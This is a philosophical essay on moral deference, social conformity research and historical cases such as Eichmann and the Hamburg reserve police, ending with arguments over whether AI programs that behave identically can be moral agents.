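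In "The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference", Sarah McGrath (2009) asks why this sort of reliance on others seems strange. We rely on other people for directions, medical advice and weather forecasts, yet it sounds odd when someone who has all the relevant facts says he believes something is wrong only because a friend told him so. McGrath suggests that people who defer in this way are badly placed to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and that doing so is part of what we want from a moral agent.

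Arridge uses a cooking example to show how this could affect credit. A man who has never cooked gets a job as a chef by wearing a hidden camera and an earpiece, through which Gordon Ramsay tells him exactly what to do. He never makes a mistake, but we would not call him an expert, because he is following Ramsay's instructions rather than responding to what is happening in the pan, as Ramsay is.

The trainee who asks Ruth resembles this chef, yet he seems to deserve some credit. In *Praise without Perfection*, Sliwa uses such cases against Arpaly's view, arguing that moral advice creates a dilemma for anyone who says that praise requires acting on right-making reasons. Ruth's advice is not what makes it right to refuse the husband, so if we interpret right-making reasons strictly, the trainee gets no praise for going to the trouble of finding out. If we interpret them loosely enough to include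 her advice, it becomes hard to say why other people's behaviour should not count as well, and then the conforming shopkeeper gets praise too.

*Moral Worth in Gettier Cases* (Sinhababu, 2024) describes an example which suggests that the credit may come from how people ask. Two people text moral questions to a wise rabbi. The rabbi answers one of them. A thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone answers the other, and by chance says just what the rabbi would have said. Only the person who reached the rabbi gains moral knowledge, but Sinhababu thinks they earn equal moral worth by acting on the answers. Huang (2025) replies that such cases do not convincingly show that moral worth does not require knowledge. Whoever is right, both people took their questions seriously, and it would be hard to praise only one of them for that.

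Deferring may even be the responsible thing to do. In "A Defense of Moral Deference" (2014), David Enoch argues that when our mistakes would wrong other people, we should reduce the risk, and that the best way is sometimes to rely on someone with better moral judgement. If the trainee insisted on judging the husband's case for himself, he might become a wiser clerk, but the woman would suffer for any mistake he made. This does not contradict Hills, since the trainee could follow Ruth's advice now and ask her to explain it later.

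Deference, unlike blind copying, is a response to reasons. The trainee has noticed that the husband's claim is difficult. He asks Ruth because he thinks she judges such things well, and he would presumably stop trusting her if she told him to keep the cash. His reasons are mostly reasons to believe Ruth. A clerk who blindly copies whoever is at the next counter would copy a thief. The trainee and the clerk might still make the same decisions for years, as long as the people around them were honest.

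If the trainee asked because he was worried about the owner, he also refuses the husband for a moral reason, even though he cannot say what was wrong with the claim. He can also give the husband an explanation to argue with: "I wasn't sure, so I asked a colleague who knows about these things." The original clerk learned his job by watching his colleagues. He was deferring to them, rather than copying them, only if he took what they did as a sign of what was right.

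### Whom people praise

Psychologists have tested how observers judge people who do good without hesitating. Clayton Critcher, Yoel Inbar and David Pizarro (2013), in "How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character", told participants about two men who each found a wallet full of cash in a supermarket car park. One man decided quickly, and the other decided only after long deliberation. When both men handed in the wallet, participants thought better of the quick one. When both kept the money, participants thought worse of the quick one. They took a quick decision to mean that the man was certain, and so had no conflicting motives.

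This fits what Arridge says about Aled and Bryony. But the participants were rating character, which does not show whether either man was a moral agent. They seem to have assumed that both were, since they condemned the quick thief more harshly and did not excuse him for failing to think. They also had no reason to think that the man who quickly returned the wallet was following a procedure. We can infer much less about a clerk's motives from his speed, because he would be just as quick if he only wanted to get through the queue.

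Jillian Jordan and colleagues (2016) ran experiments with real money for "Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness". In one, participants could pay to help another player, and could choose whether to check the exact cost first. A different participant then decided how much money to entrust to the helper, who was free to keep it. People entrusted more to helpers who had helped without checking the cost, and these helpers did return more of the money. A second experiment, which measured how long people spent considering the cost, had similar results.

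Participants were also more likely to help without calculating when they knew that others could see how they made the decision. Some of the unhesitating helpers may therefore have acted for the sake of their reputation, like Kant's honest shopkeeper, though possibly without being aware of it. The experiments measured whom people trusted and who repaid that trust, not whether the helpers acted for moral reasons. Speed alone is poor evidence of such reasons, since clerk B never pauses over a claim, even when the claimant is a stalker.

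## Roles, ritual and shared convention

The lost-property clerk learned his job by watching his colleagues, and their example could have influenced him in three ways. He might have taken it as *evidence* that returning wallets on a good description is probably a sensible way to run the counter, since six experienced clerks do it. He might have feared *disapproval*, since a new clerk who insists on seeing identity papers holds up the queue and annoys his colleagues. Or he might have followed a *convention*, which gives each person a reason to do something because the others do it. For example, the clerks might leave a red tag on the shelf when they return a wallet. A blue tag would work just as well if they all used it, but a clerk who switched to blue on his own would leave his colleagues looking for wallets that were no longer there.

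Psychologists have mostly studied people who conform because they think the group knows better or because they want its approval. *Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024) traces this distinction to Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, who drew it in 1955. A British driver who keeps left fits neither description very well. She does not keep left because she thinks other drivers know which side is better, and she would do it even if nobody scolded her for driving on the right. David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), explains such cases as solutions to coordination problems. More than one arrangement would work, but everyone wants to do what the others do and expects them to stick to the existing arrangement.

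Other people's conduct is good evidence only if they have not all copied each other. Suppose the clerk has no idea whether the procedure is safe, and three colleagues, each right about such things 70% of the time, tell him that it is. If they judged independently, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)³, or nearly 13 to 1, so he can be about 93% confident. If two of them repeated what the third said, he should be only 70% confident. Colleagues who trust each other's judgement may therefore know much less than they seem to.

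### Asch's lines

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which a student sat with six to eight others and each said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were secretly working for the psychologist, Solomon Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. People make mistakes in this task less than 1% of the time without group pressure, but with it the 123 students tested gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of the students never did, while others did nearly every time.

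Asch interviewed the students afterwards. Some who yielded had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others right. Some thought they must have a defect and tried desperately to hide it. Many went along even though they suspected that the others were "sheep" following whoever spoke first, which would make the majority's answer no better evidence than one person's. Students yielded both because they took the majority's answer as evidence and because they feared standing out, and some perhaps had both reasons.

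Many of the students who held out trusted their eyes, but some came to believe that the majority was right and still reported what they saw, because they thought they were obliged to. This second group was also following a shared standard, that a witness should describe what she saw and not what everyone else says they saw.

A single opponent had little effect, and students got only 3.6% of answers wrong. Two opponents raised this to 13.6% and three to 31.8%, after which adding more people, up to fifteen, made little difference. An ally mattered much more, and students made only a quarter as many errors when one other person in the room answered correctly. Errors also fell, to 9%, when the other dissenter was even more wrong than the majority. His answers were no evidence that the student was right, but they did show that people in the room could make mistakes. Many students had probably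 mainly needed somebody else to disagree with the majority.

Franzen and Mader repeated Asch's experiment at the University of Bern (*The power of social influence*, 2023). They recruited 210 people and analysed the answers of 202. Each participant sat with five confederates, who answered wrongly on six of ten rounds. On those rounds, participants gave wrong answers 33% of the time, close to Asch's figure. In a second group, where each correct answer earned one Swiss franc, the rate was 25%. A franc is not much money, so the result does not show how many people would have kept conforming if an error had meant losing something they cared about.

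Participants also answered five yes-or-no political questions. When the confederates all said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants said the same. When the confederates all said the opposite, 29% of participants said that unions should have more power. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. Because the two groups faced opposite pressures, each may have moved less than 38 points from what its members would have said alone. Franzen and Mader also point out that many participants may rarely have thought about these questions before.

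To find out whether people believe what they say in such experiments, researchers can compare their public answers with private ones. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* warns that the participant usually writes down her private answer while everybody else speaks aloud, and that this difference may itself affect what she does.

### Conformity about right and wrong

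Kundu and Cummins (2013) adapted Asch's line-judging experiment, in which a wrong answer harms nobody, to moral dilemmas. People judged the dilemmas either alone or in a group of confederates whose answers mostly went against the usual verdict. Those in the group were less willing to permit acts that people normally accept, and more willing to permit acts that people normally condemn. Capuano and Chekroun (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, record this as a strong effect, but Kundu and Cummins tested only 33 participants, all students in the United States.

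Bostyn and Roets (2017), in *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, showed participants invented figures for how most people had answered, rather than using confederates. In their two studies, participants judged dilemmas in which harming one person would prevent greater harm to others. They conformed strongly to a *deontological* majority, which held that the harm was wrong whatever good it did, but hardly at all to a *consequentialist* one, which held that the better outcome justified it. One explanation is that people who accept such trade-offs look untrustworthy, so participants risk less by joining the deontological side. However, Hennig and Rebholz, in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, note that Bostyn and Roets asked for judgements only after showing the figures, so the studies did not measure whether anyone changed an answer.

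Bostyn later worked on an experiment that points the other way. Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2024) put moral dilemmas to 120 adults on Zoom, either alone or after four confederates had answered. They found statistically significant conformity on four of eight dilemmas, three under consequentialist pressure and one under deontological pressure. The raw shifts were much more similar, at 8 to 18 percentage points under consequentialist pressure and 10 to 16 under deontological pressure. In one dilemma, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Nobody who answered alone approved, but 15% did after the four confederates had said yes. A rise from zero is easier to detect than an equal fall from 70%, so these results don't establish an asymmetry in either direction.

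People may conform less when they see a question as a moral one. In a study of 170 students that Capuano and Chekroun include in their review, Aramovich and colleagues found that people with strong moral convictions about torture resisted the majority both in public and in private. Lisciandra and colleagues found less conformity about moral norms than about social ones. But people still often conform in their moral judgements. Bocian and colleagues asked 103 people to judge privately whether various characters were mainly good or bad, and then to judge them again at least two weeks later, after three confederates had contradicted their earlier answers. The participants changed their verdicts 43% of the time. Some would probably have changed their answers anyway, since the researchers had chosen behaviour that earlier raters found only moderately wrong.

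One ally or one franc was enough to change what many of the people who conformed said, so they could still respond to something other than the group. The experiments therefore don't suggest that people who conform have stopped being moral agents, but they do make it doubtful that someone's agreement with her neighbours shows what she would think without them. They also leave open what happens when the pressure lasts for years, people are in uniform and lives are at stake.

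### Eichmann and thoughtlessness

Adolf Eichmann organised the transport of Jews from much of Europe to the Nazi death camps. Hannah Arendt attended his trial in Jerusalem in 1961 and found him neither stupid nor monstrous. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she describes a careerist who talked in clichés and could not look at anything from another person's point of view. She called this thoughtlessness, and the phrase "the banality of evil" comes from the book's subtitle. Eichmann told the court that he had tried to live by Kant's moral philosophy, and he gave a roughly accurate statement of it. Arendt thought he had kept Kant's demand that a person do more than obey, but had replaced his own reason with Hitler's will.

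Arendt did not think thoughtlessness excused Eichmann. At the end of *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, she writes the speech she wishes the judges had made. In it, they accept for the sake of argument that only bad luck made him a willing instrument of mass murder, but they still condemn him to death because obedience and support are the same in politics.

In her 1964 lecture "Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship", Hannah Arendt observed that respectable Germans had exchanged one set of moral rules for another almost overnight. She thought this showed that the habit of holding on to rules helps very little. The people who refused to take part were often doubters, who asked whether they could live with themselves if they took part.

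The philosopher and historian Bettina Stangneth has shown that Arendt was largely wrong about Eichmann. For *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), she studied the notes he wrote while hiding in Argentina and the transcripts of long conversations he had there in 1957 with Willem Sassen, a former member of the SS, and other sympathisers. Arendt had seen only a small part of this material. Among these friends, Eichmann called himself a fanatical warrior as well as a cautious bureaucrat, and said he regretted that they had not killed all 10.3 million of the Jews they had counted. He had also written at length against the idea of a universal morality. The dull clerk who had only followed orders, as he presented himself at his trial, was to a large extent a role he played to save his life.

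Roger Berkowitz has defended Arendt by arguing that she saw Eichmann as a man who committed himself to a movement and then stopped questioning it, not as a robot. On this reading, even an ardent ideologue can be thoughtless. This is fair to the text, since Arendt's complaint was that Eichmann could not imagine other people's point of view, not that he had no beliefs. But Eichmann also reflected on his cause, wrote about it and defended it to others. If he could do all that and still be thoughtless, then thoughtlessness isn't the same as acting without reflection, and he is no longer an example of a man who did evil because he merely went along.

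A better example is the battalion of nearly 500 German reserve policemen, many of them middle-aged men from Hamburg, that the historian Christopher Browning studied in *Ordinary Men* (1992). In July 1942 their commander told them that they had to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a village in Poland, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen stepped forward. The others killed at least 1,500 people that day, though some found ways to drop out once the shooting had begun. Browning gives several reasons why most of the men took part, but he emphasizes conformity. A man who stepped forward left the shooting to his comrades and perhaps looked weak in front of them. Daniel Goldhagen, who used much of the same evidence, thought that most of the men killed willingly because they hated Jews.

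If Browning is even partly right, Arendt's general claim still holds: people can do terrible things without great conviction, because those around them are doing them. But the men of the battalion were still moral agents that morning. Their commander had just told many of them that they could refuse, and the few who refused showed the others that it was possible.

### MacIntyre's railwayman

In "Social Structures and Their Threats to Moral Agency" (1999), Alasdair MacIntyre imagines a man who is closer to the clerk than Eichmann was. He calls him J, for *jemand*, German for "somebody". J grew up in a society of well-defined roles and learned that a good person does the duties of his own role and does not meddle in other people's. He became a railway official who scheduled trains. Early in his career he was mildly curious about what the trains carried, but his superiors told him firmly that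 this was not his concern, and he got into the habit of not noticing. He kept the habit when the freight was munitions and the passengers were Jews on their way to extermination camps. Questioned later, he says sincerely that he did not know, that it was not for someone in his position to know, and that he did his duty.

J's defence has a respectable theory behind it. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, summarise the sociologist Max Weber's account of the ideal official, who carries out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". Officials give up some freedom to act on their own morality, and in return they bear little or no blame for what they do in their role. This seems reasonable when a tax official applies a law she voted against, because we would not want each official to collect only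 the taxes she believed in.

But in Schmitz and Bryson's account, officials escape blame only while they follow the rules and remain transparently answerable to people with legitimate authority, who in a democracy are answerable to voters. Nobody in J's chain of command was answerable to the people on the trains. Officials also cannot hand over all of their judgement, because no set of instructions covers every case. Schmitz and Bryson also cite Bernardo Zacka, who argues that public services depend on officials with different moral dispositions, who correct one another and sometimes question an instruction or blow the whistle.

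In MacIntyre's own answer, people can be moral agents only if they see themselves as more than the sum of their roles, with qualities of mind and character that they bring to each one. They must also see themselves as able to judge their society's standards, not only apply them, and as answerable to others as human beings as well as role-holders. A society like J's makes this difficult by dividing life into compartments, each with its own norms. MacIntyre had seen a mild form of this division in the 1970s, when he took part in a study of American power companies. Executives answered much the same question somewhat differently depending on whether they were answering as executives, parents or concerned citizens, and they seemed unaware of doing so.

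MacIntyre holds J responsible, even though J's society never let him become a full moral agent, because he thinks a divided life takes effort. J has to keep what he knows as a father or a newspaper reader from influencing him at work. He and his colleagues help one another avoid asking questions, so J is a "co-author" of his own condition. His ignorance does not excuse him, because it is part of what he is responsible for.

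This reply is persuasive about J, who once wanted to know what was in the trains and learned to stop wanting to. It would be less persuasive about someone whose upbringing had left him unable even to form the question. MacIntyre thinks people learn to judge their society's standards partly by talking, in families, schools and workplaces, to others who will challenge them. A man who had never had such a conversation would have played no part in making himself what he was, and it would be harder to say what he had failed to do.

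MacIntyre names two virtues that a compartmentalised life destroys. People with *integrity* are the same kind of person in every social setting, and people with *constancy* pursue the same goods over long periods, whatever new settings require of them. Both virtues make people easier to predict. The clerk who refused a stalker only when his supervisor was watching lacked integrity in this sense, which made him harder for his colleagues to rely on. MacIntyre therefore treats one kind of sameness as a sign of agency, contrary to the argument from individuality, on which sameness is a sign that agency is missing.

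However, constancy tells us something about a person only when her surroundings push her to change and she could have changed, as when an honest clerk moves to an office where everyone steals cash and stays honest. Sameness alone is not enough, since J was punctual for decades whatever his trains carried, and even a milestone stays the same whoever is near it.

### A way without a crossroads

MacIntyre's agent stands back from her roles to judge them, but the American philosopher Herbert Fingarette thought Confucius had described a full moral life in which people hardly do this. In *Confucius: The Secular as Sacred* (1972), he concentrates on *li*, the rites and forms of conduct that governed everything from sacrifices to greetings. His modern example is the handshake. I put out my hand, you turn and raise yours, and neither of us commands the other or thinks about what to do. If we both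 mean it, we have shown each other respect, which we could not have done without a shared form. For Fingarette, people become fully human by taking part in such forms, not by expressing an inner self that already existed.

Fingarette also claims that the *Analects*, the collection of sayings attributed to Confucius, has no developed idea of choosing between real alternatives. Confucius constantly speaks of a Way but never mentions a crossroads. A person either follows the Way or strays from it through ignorance or weakness. In one passage, a duke boasts of a man so upright that he testified against his father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that where he comes from, fathers cover up for sons and sons for fathers, and that this is uprightness. He does not treat the case as a dilemma, though a modern reader expects a painful conflict of duties, like the one in Levy's example of the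 son whose father embezzles.

Critics think Fingarette has left out too much. The historian Benjamin Schwartz objected in *The World of Thought in Ancient China* (1985) that the *Analects* is full of concern for people's inner lives. According to one saying, an army can lose its commander, but nobody can take away even a common man's will. Confucius also complains that people think they honour their parents by feeding them, and asks how this differs, without reverence, from feeding their dogs and horses.

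Another passage shows Confucius deciding which customs to follow. The rites prescribed a linen ceremonial cap, but he accepted the popular change to silk, which was more economical. The rites also prescribed bowing before going up the steps of the hall. Most people now bowed at the top, but he thought this arrogant and continued to bow at the bottom. Kwong-loi Shun, in "Jen and Li in the *Analects*" (1993), uses this passage to show that Confucius could accept or reject a change to the rites for a reason. Confucius is thus more than a conformist, though he does not choose his own way of life as Mill would have liked.

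Fingarette accepts that a ceremony can fail because people perform it clumsily, or because they perform it smoothly but mechanically, without seriousness. He claims that this seriousness lies in how someone takes part, not in a separate choice made beforehand. If so, the clerk's lack of deliberation matters less than whether he is engaged when he hands over the wallet. A clerk who looks at the traveller and is glad for her could then be taking part seriously, even if he learned every gesture from the person at the next counter.

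### The village worthy

In the *Analects*, Confucius calls the "village worthy", a person who matches convention and does nothing more, the thief of virtue. The *Mencius*, a later Confucian text, explains why. Critics can find no specific fault in the village worthy. He seems loyal, trustworthy and free of corruption, everybody likes him, and he thinks well of himself. But he agrees with whatever is current and sees no reason to aim higher than the approval of his contemporaries. Confucius is said to have hated him as he hated weeds that look like young grain, because people might mistake him for a good man.

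Confucius's charge against the village worthy must be that he takes his standard from the villagers' approval, not that he conforms to the rites, since Confucius wanted everyone to do that. Disapproval moves him, as it moved subjects in the conformity experiments, and he has come to mistake this for goodness. In another passage, a disciple asks about a man whom the whole village likes. Confucius replies that this is not enough, and that it would be better if the good villagers liked him and the bad ones disliked him. A man whom everyone likes has presumably never opposed anyone, even someone who deserved it.

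The village worthy is a moral agent on any ordinary view, and Mencius treats him as one by condemning him. But his case is a good reason to distrust a spotless record as evidence of good character. In a decent village, he and a good person might act identically for a lifetime, like the honest shopkeepers on the honest street.

### Practising morality with others

Suppose a clerk tries to avoid the village worthy's fault by working out for himself how to treat people. He concludes that small talk is insincere and that apologies for slow service are dishonest, so he hands over each wallet in silence and turns away. He may have good arguments, but the travellers will think he despises them.

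In *Moral Aims* (2016), a collection of her essays, the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun argues that we have two aims when we try to be moral. One is to get it right, by finding standards that would survive criticism. The other is to practise morality with other people, which requires standards that they actually share and recognise. In her essay on civility, she argues that being civil means *showing* people respect or consideration, which we can only do in ways they understand. Conventions of politeness work rather like a language, so nobody can decide alone that a turned back means respect.

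This gives conformity a moral point apart from evidence or the fear of disapproval. A convention of courtesy lets a stranger see that she matters, whereas the red tag on the shelf only saves the clerks trouble. Demands for justification also depend on shared standards. Because the traveller and the clerk both know roughly what people may expect of a lost-property office, the traveller can complain that the clerk should have asked a suspicious claimant another question.

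Calhoun accepts that shared standards may be unjust, and does not think this problem can always be comfortably resolved. Someone who rejects a bad convention may be right and still fail at practising morality with others, because to them her conduct looks like rudeness or madness. In "Responsibility and Reproach" (1989), she considers wrongs that most people do not yet recognise as wrongs, such as some everyday forms of sexism. People who never had a chance to learn better may not be blameworthy, but Calhoun thinks others may still reproach them, partly because nobody would learn the new standard if everyone kept excusing those who had not heard of it.

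Calhoun's two aims also explain why conforming too readily for the sake of good relations would be a mistake. In "Standing for Something" (1995), she argues that integrity is partly a social virtue, because people working out together how to live need each other's honest judgement. Someone who hides hers to avoid conflict lets the others down. Asch similarly ended his article by saying that social life requires consensus, but that consensus is productive only if each person contributes independently from his own experience. For the same reason, the clerk could learn more from three colleagues who had each thought about the procedure than from three who had copied one another.

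### Answering for a role

If a lost-property clerk gives a traveller's wallet to a thief and the traveller complains, the clerk answers *from* his role when he says only that clerks hand over wallets when the description fits, and that this one fitted. He answers *for* his role when he also explains why a lost-property office should work that way, or admits that perhaps it should not. A simple answer would do, such as "Most people have lost their papers as well, so we can't ask for them, but I should have wondered about him." J gave only the first kind of answer and thought his answers were complete.

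Following a role is empty when a person is willing to consider only the role's rules. This emptiness, like the difference between clerks A and B, may not show on an ordinary day, but it can show when the office's customs change for the worse. Confucius wore silk as everyone else did, but he bowed below the steps when almost no one else did because he understood the purpose of the bow.

An accountable clerk does not have to oppose the office alone either. He might take the complaint to his manager, ask Ruth what she would have done, or refuse one claim and keep following the procedure for the rest of the day. Asch's students resisted the majority much better with one ally than alone, so a clerk's ability to question his role may depend a good deal on whether a colleague will question it with him.

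But someone who follows a role emptily is still accountable. J and the village worthy can both fairly be blamed, because each could have looked further and had got used to not looking. Only a person who could never have seen past the role would be exempt, and few adults are like that, since most occupy several roles that do not fit together neatly. The clerk, for example, is also a son. If his mother lost her wallet to a thief with a good memory, he would probably want to know why nobody at the counter had asked another question.

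## Whether machines built to behave alike can be moral agents

Suppose the railway replaces its lost-property clerks with a computer program. The same program runs at a thousand counters. It talks to travellers, compares their descriptions with the items on the shelves, and unlocks a drawer when it finds a match. If it accepts "brownish" as a match for tan at one counter, it does so at all of them. The program does nothing outside this job, so it raises the wide question of whether a being that never acts in any other way can be a moral agent.

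Most of the objections to the clerk are no stronger against the program. The program is predictable, but so is an honest friend. Its copies behave alike because they have a common origin, like two clerks who attended the same training course. Strictly speaking, they do not conform to one another, since nothing that happens at one counter affects the next. Making each copy behave differently would not help, because a thousand Mauds would be no closer to moral agency than one. The more serious doubts are about where the program's judgements come from, and whether anybody is there to make them.

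### Decisions for someone

Sparrow, who imagined Adam asking an app about his father's treatment, concludes that machines cannot be moral at all. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A moral decision is always a decision *for* a particular person, who remains responsible for it whoever advises her.
2. A decision can be someone's in this way only if it makes sense to suppose that she might feel remorse for it.
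3. This makes sense only for a being whose life guilt could blight and forgiveness could transform, and whose face and body let others tell real remorse from a pretence.
4. Machines have no such lives, faces or bodies.
5. So no moral decision is ever a decision for a machine, and machines can only imitate ethics.

Sparrow limits the conclusion to the foreseeable future, but he struggles to imagine it changing. If a machine ever lived alongside us in the way this requires, he suspects we would no longer be sure it was a machine.

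Sparrow adds that machines lack moral authority. We listen to some people on moral questions because of how they have lived, while others can say the same thing and have nothing to teach us. A sentiment may be profound from a moral exemplar and banal on a tea towel. A machine cannot stand behind its words, so he thinks it can give moral advice only in the way that a book can.

Sparrow's test does not depend on how many copies of a machine exist. A machine that was the only one of its kind would also fail, whereas a thousand identical beings that could feel remorse would pass because each could regret its own actions.

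The second step may seem to exempt ruthless people who never feel remorse. Sparrow can answer that we understand what it would mean for a swindler to feel remorse, and we hold its absence against him. The demand for an expressive face and body is harder to defend. If a man with complete facial paralysis wrote to a woman he had injured, she might well believe that he was sorry. Sparrow could say that she trusts the letter because she knows what human lives are like, but that would make the kind of life he leads more important than his face.

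Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, accepts much of Sparrow's picture of ethics but not his conclusion about machines. In her version of the story of Adam and his father, an AI called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam cannot decide about his father, time is running out, and nobody else knows either of them well. He considers tossing a coin, but that seems flippant, and he accepts Hal's offer to work out what he should do, given his own values and history and his father's values. He knows that he alone will be responsible for the outcome. Gogoshin thinks we would not criticise this Adam.

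She is probably right, since Adam has taken the decision seriously. But as she admits, this makes Hal a good adviser and not yet a moral agent, because Hal may have no values of its own. Hal is limited even as an adviser, because if Adam were selfish and wanted his inheritance, an accurate prediction of his choice would be poor moral advice.

Gogoshin's other points apply more directly to the program at the counters. She says that most moral mistakes come from weakness of will, impulsiveness, selfishness and inattention, and a machine might be better than we are at following its own advice. The program will never steal a banknote or miss a question because it is distracted. She also doubts that remorse is the only possible basis for morality. Humans may need remorse and empathy to notice what matters morally and to be moved by it, but a machine might do both in some other way. This is only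 a possibility, but Sparrow needs to rule it out.

Gogoshin also considers the objection that a machine can never author its own values. She replies that human values also come at least partly from outside, and that philosophers have not settled when people can claim those values as their own. This fits what we found with Fromm's fisherman, who had learned to read the wind from others but still judged the weather for himself.

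### Verdicts borrowed from other people

Even if values may come from outside, it might matter whether a machine takes only its values from other people or its verdicts as well. Gudmunsen imagines a "Moral Decision Machine" that copies human verdicts. Its designers have collected snapshots of human moral decisions from hundreds of years of history, each recording the circumstances and what the person did. In a new situation, the machine finds a snapshot that matches in every relevant respect and does what that person did. During a siege, for example, it might copy a cautious hostage negotiator. If the hostage-taker then refuses to surrender, the snapshot no longer matches, and the machine might switch to copying a negotiator who stormed the building.

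Gudmunsen argues that this machine responds adequately to moral reasons. The people in the snapshots responded to the reasons in their situations, and the machine does what they did when the same reasons are present. It might seem erratic, but he thinks it would be about as competent as the average human. It would do this without emotions, consciousness or any rulebook meant to cover all of morality.

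Gudmunsen still denies that the machine is a moral agent, because it depends entirely on moral deference. He draws on the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who thinks that people who defer about morality are guided by beliefs that do not express who they are. The machine has no values that its actions could express, so Gudmunsen concludes that it is not autonomous and therefore not responsible. He thinks the same may be true of programs that learn from a supervisor's feedback. He considers large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing, a borderline case.

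The machine may have a weaker claim to moral agency than Gudmunsen says. It would keep the cash from a wallet if the best match in its database was a thief. In that respect it is more like the clerk who blindly copies his neighbour than the trainee who deferred to Ruth. It is doubtful whether the machine itself responds to moral reasons, or whether only the people in its database did. Gudmunsen says the database belongs to the machine as much as a brain belongs to a person. That seems fair, but a person can sometimes use her brain to tell a good precedent from a bad one.

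Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, which then determine how the model responds, even to questions nobody has asked before. The model does not look up a past decision and repeat it. If the program at the counter turned away a stalker whose story resembled nothing in its training, it would be hard to name anyone it had deferred to. It would have learned from people, as Ruth did when somebody taught her that stealing is wrong.

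Gudmunsen worries more generally that a designed system defers to its designers simply by being as they made it. He thinks certain kinds of design might avoid this, but he prefers to let artificial agents evolve, so that nobody gives them their moral capacities.

### Design and upbringing

In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) treats design as a kind of manipulation. He starts with companies, which many philosophers hold responsible for their actions even though a company has no consciousness of its own. Machines seem to resemble companies, since people create both for a purpose and both can weigh options and represent harm.

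Courtenage explains where the resemblance ends by distinguishing limits on what someone can do from interference with how he chooses. Suppose X secretly arranges things so that Y can only do what will make Z suffer. Y may still be responsible if he does what he wants. But if X alters Y's mind so that Y cannot conceive of sparing Z, Y is not responsible. Courtenage thinks a machine is permanently in this second position, because its design determines its goals and how it evaluates its options. A company is not, because its human members have their own wills and can rewrite its policies.

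In his view, adding chance to the machine would not make it free. Someone who rolls a die to decide whether to hurt a person is responsible because she chose to obey the die, but the machine's designers made that choice for it. Letting the machine rewrite its own code would not help either, because it would have to evaluate its design by standards that came from the same design.

This last argument would also apply to humans. A woman who questions her upbringing does so with a mind that her genes and upbringing gave her. If she can still make progress, it is because she can rely on some of her values while she examines others, and Courtenage's argument does not show that a machine could not do the same.

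Other differences between design and upbringing are matters of degree. Developers make a machine to serve their own purposes, but some parents raise a son to take over the shop. A machine knows nothing of its design, Courtenage says, but small children know nothing of how they are being raised either, and a developer could tell a machine how it was made. Designers might control a machine more completely than parents control a child, but Courtenage allows that a sufficiently "weak" design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible. He imagines a robot whose only instructions are to make people happy by being happy itself, and to learn how from the happy people it meets. He compares this with the philosopher Michael Garnett's view that teachers and others can influence us a good deal and still leave us free enough. But a weak design would not be enough by itself. If developers failed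 to control what a program learned, its values would owe more to accident, and that would not make them its own.

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) liken current AI systems to people who grew up under strong oppressive socialisation, because training imposes values on the systems, often including human prejudices, that they cannot critically revise. Yet people who grow up under oppressive norms are usually moral agents. Huckleberry Finn learned from everyone he knew that helping Jim was theft, but he still responded to Jim as a person.

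Huck's case suggests that we should ask what a being can respond to now and worry less about who shaped it. A program would have a better claim to judgement of its own if it could respond to a moral reason that its training had ignored or taught it to discount. A child usually gets to practise this by arguing with her parents, who sometimes give way. Whether a program does depends on how its developers train it, and they may have good reasons not to want one that overrules what they taught it.

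### Moral agency without a mind

These arguments assume that a moral agent must at least act for moral reasons. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set a much lower standard in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004). They count a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. They are willing to call a search-and-rescue dog a moral agent because it does good, even though we cannot hold it responsible, since finding people is a game to the dog.

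On this view, the program is a moral agent if it can adapt in the required way, because giving a stalker his ex-girlfriend's address does harm. Floridi and Sanders want to be able to say that an artificial agent did something bad, and to correct or remove it, without blaming it or first finding a guilty human. This is useful, but it does not help with the original question. Clerk B, who never refuses anyone, also causes good and harm, and we wanted to know whether he does so *for* a moral reason.

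Semler calls such definitions revisionary and argues from a stricter one. Imagine a team of philosophers and engineers who can build any capacity into a robot except phenomenal consciousness, so that there is nothing it is like to be the robot. Semler identifies four capacities that a moral agent needs and argues that the robot could have them all:

- *Intentional action* requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker to write on a whiteboard, without any accompanying feeling.
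- *Moral concepts* include some, such as pain, that we partly learn from experience. But we also think about other people's pain, which we do not feel, and the robot could know that pain is bad and how it affects people.
- *Responsiveness to moral reasons* often draws on feelings in human beings, but feelings can also mislead them, and reasoning can do the same work.
- *Moral understanding*, in Hills's sense, consists of abilities to explain and to reason, which need no feeling.

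The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that a competent moral agent need not have felt every kind of pain, but must have some sense of what pain and pleasure are. Semler replies that people can understand why it matters that someone is a refugee without having been one, and why it might be wrong to harm an octopus without having any idea what its suffering is like. But the people in these examples have all felt something. Semler admits this, and accepts that her conclusion is partly speculative because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. Her argument does shift some of the burden to those who think some feeling is necessary, who have to explain what it adds.

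None of this implies that existing programs are moral agents, and Semler says that simple chatbots are not. But we can look for the four capacities in a program. The program at the counter must be able to treat the stalker's question about the address as a reason to keep the drawer shut, though it need not dread what he will do.

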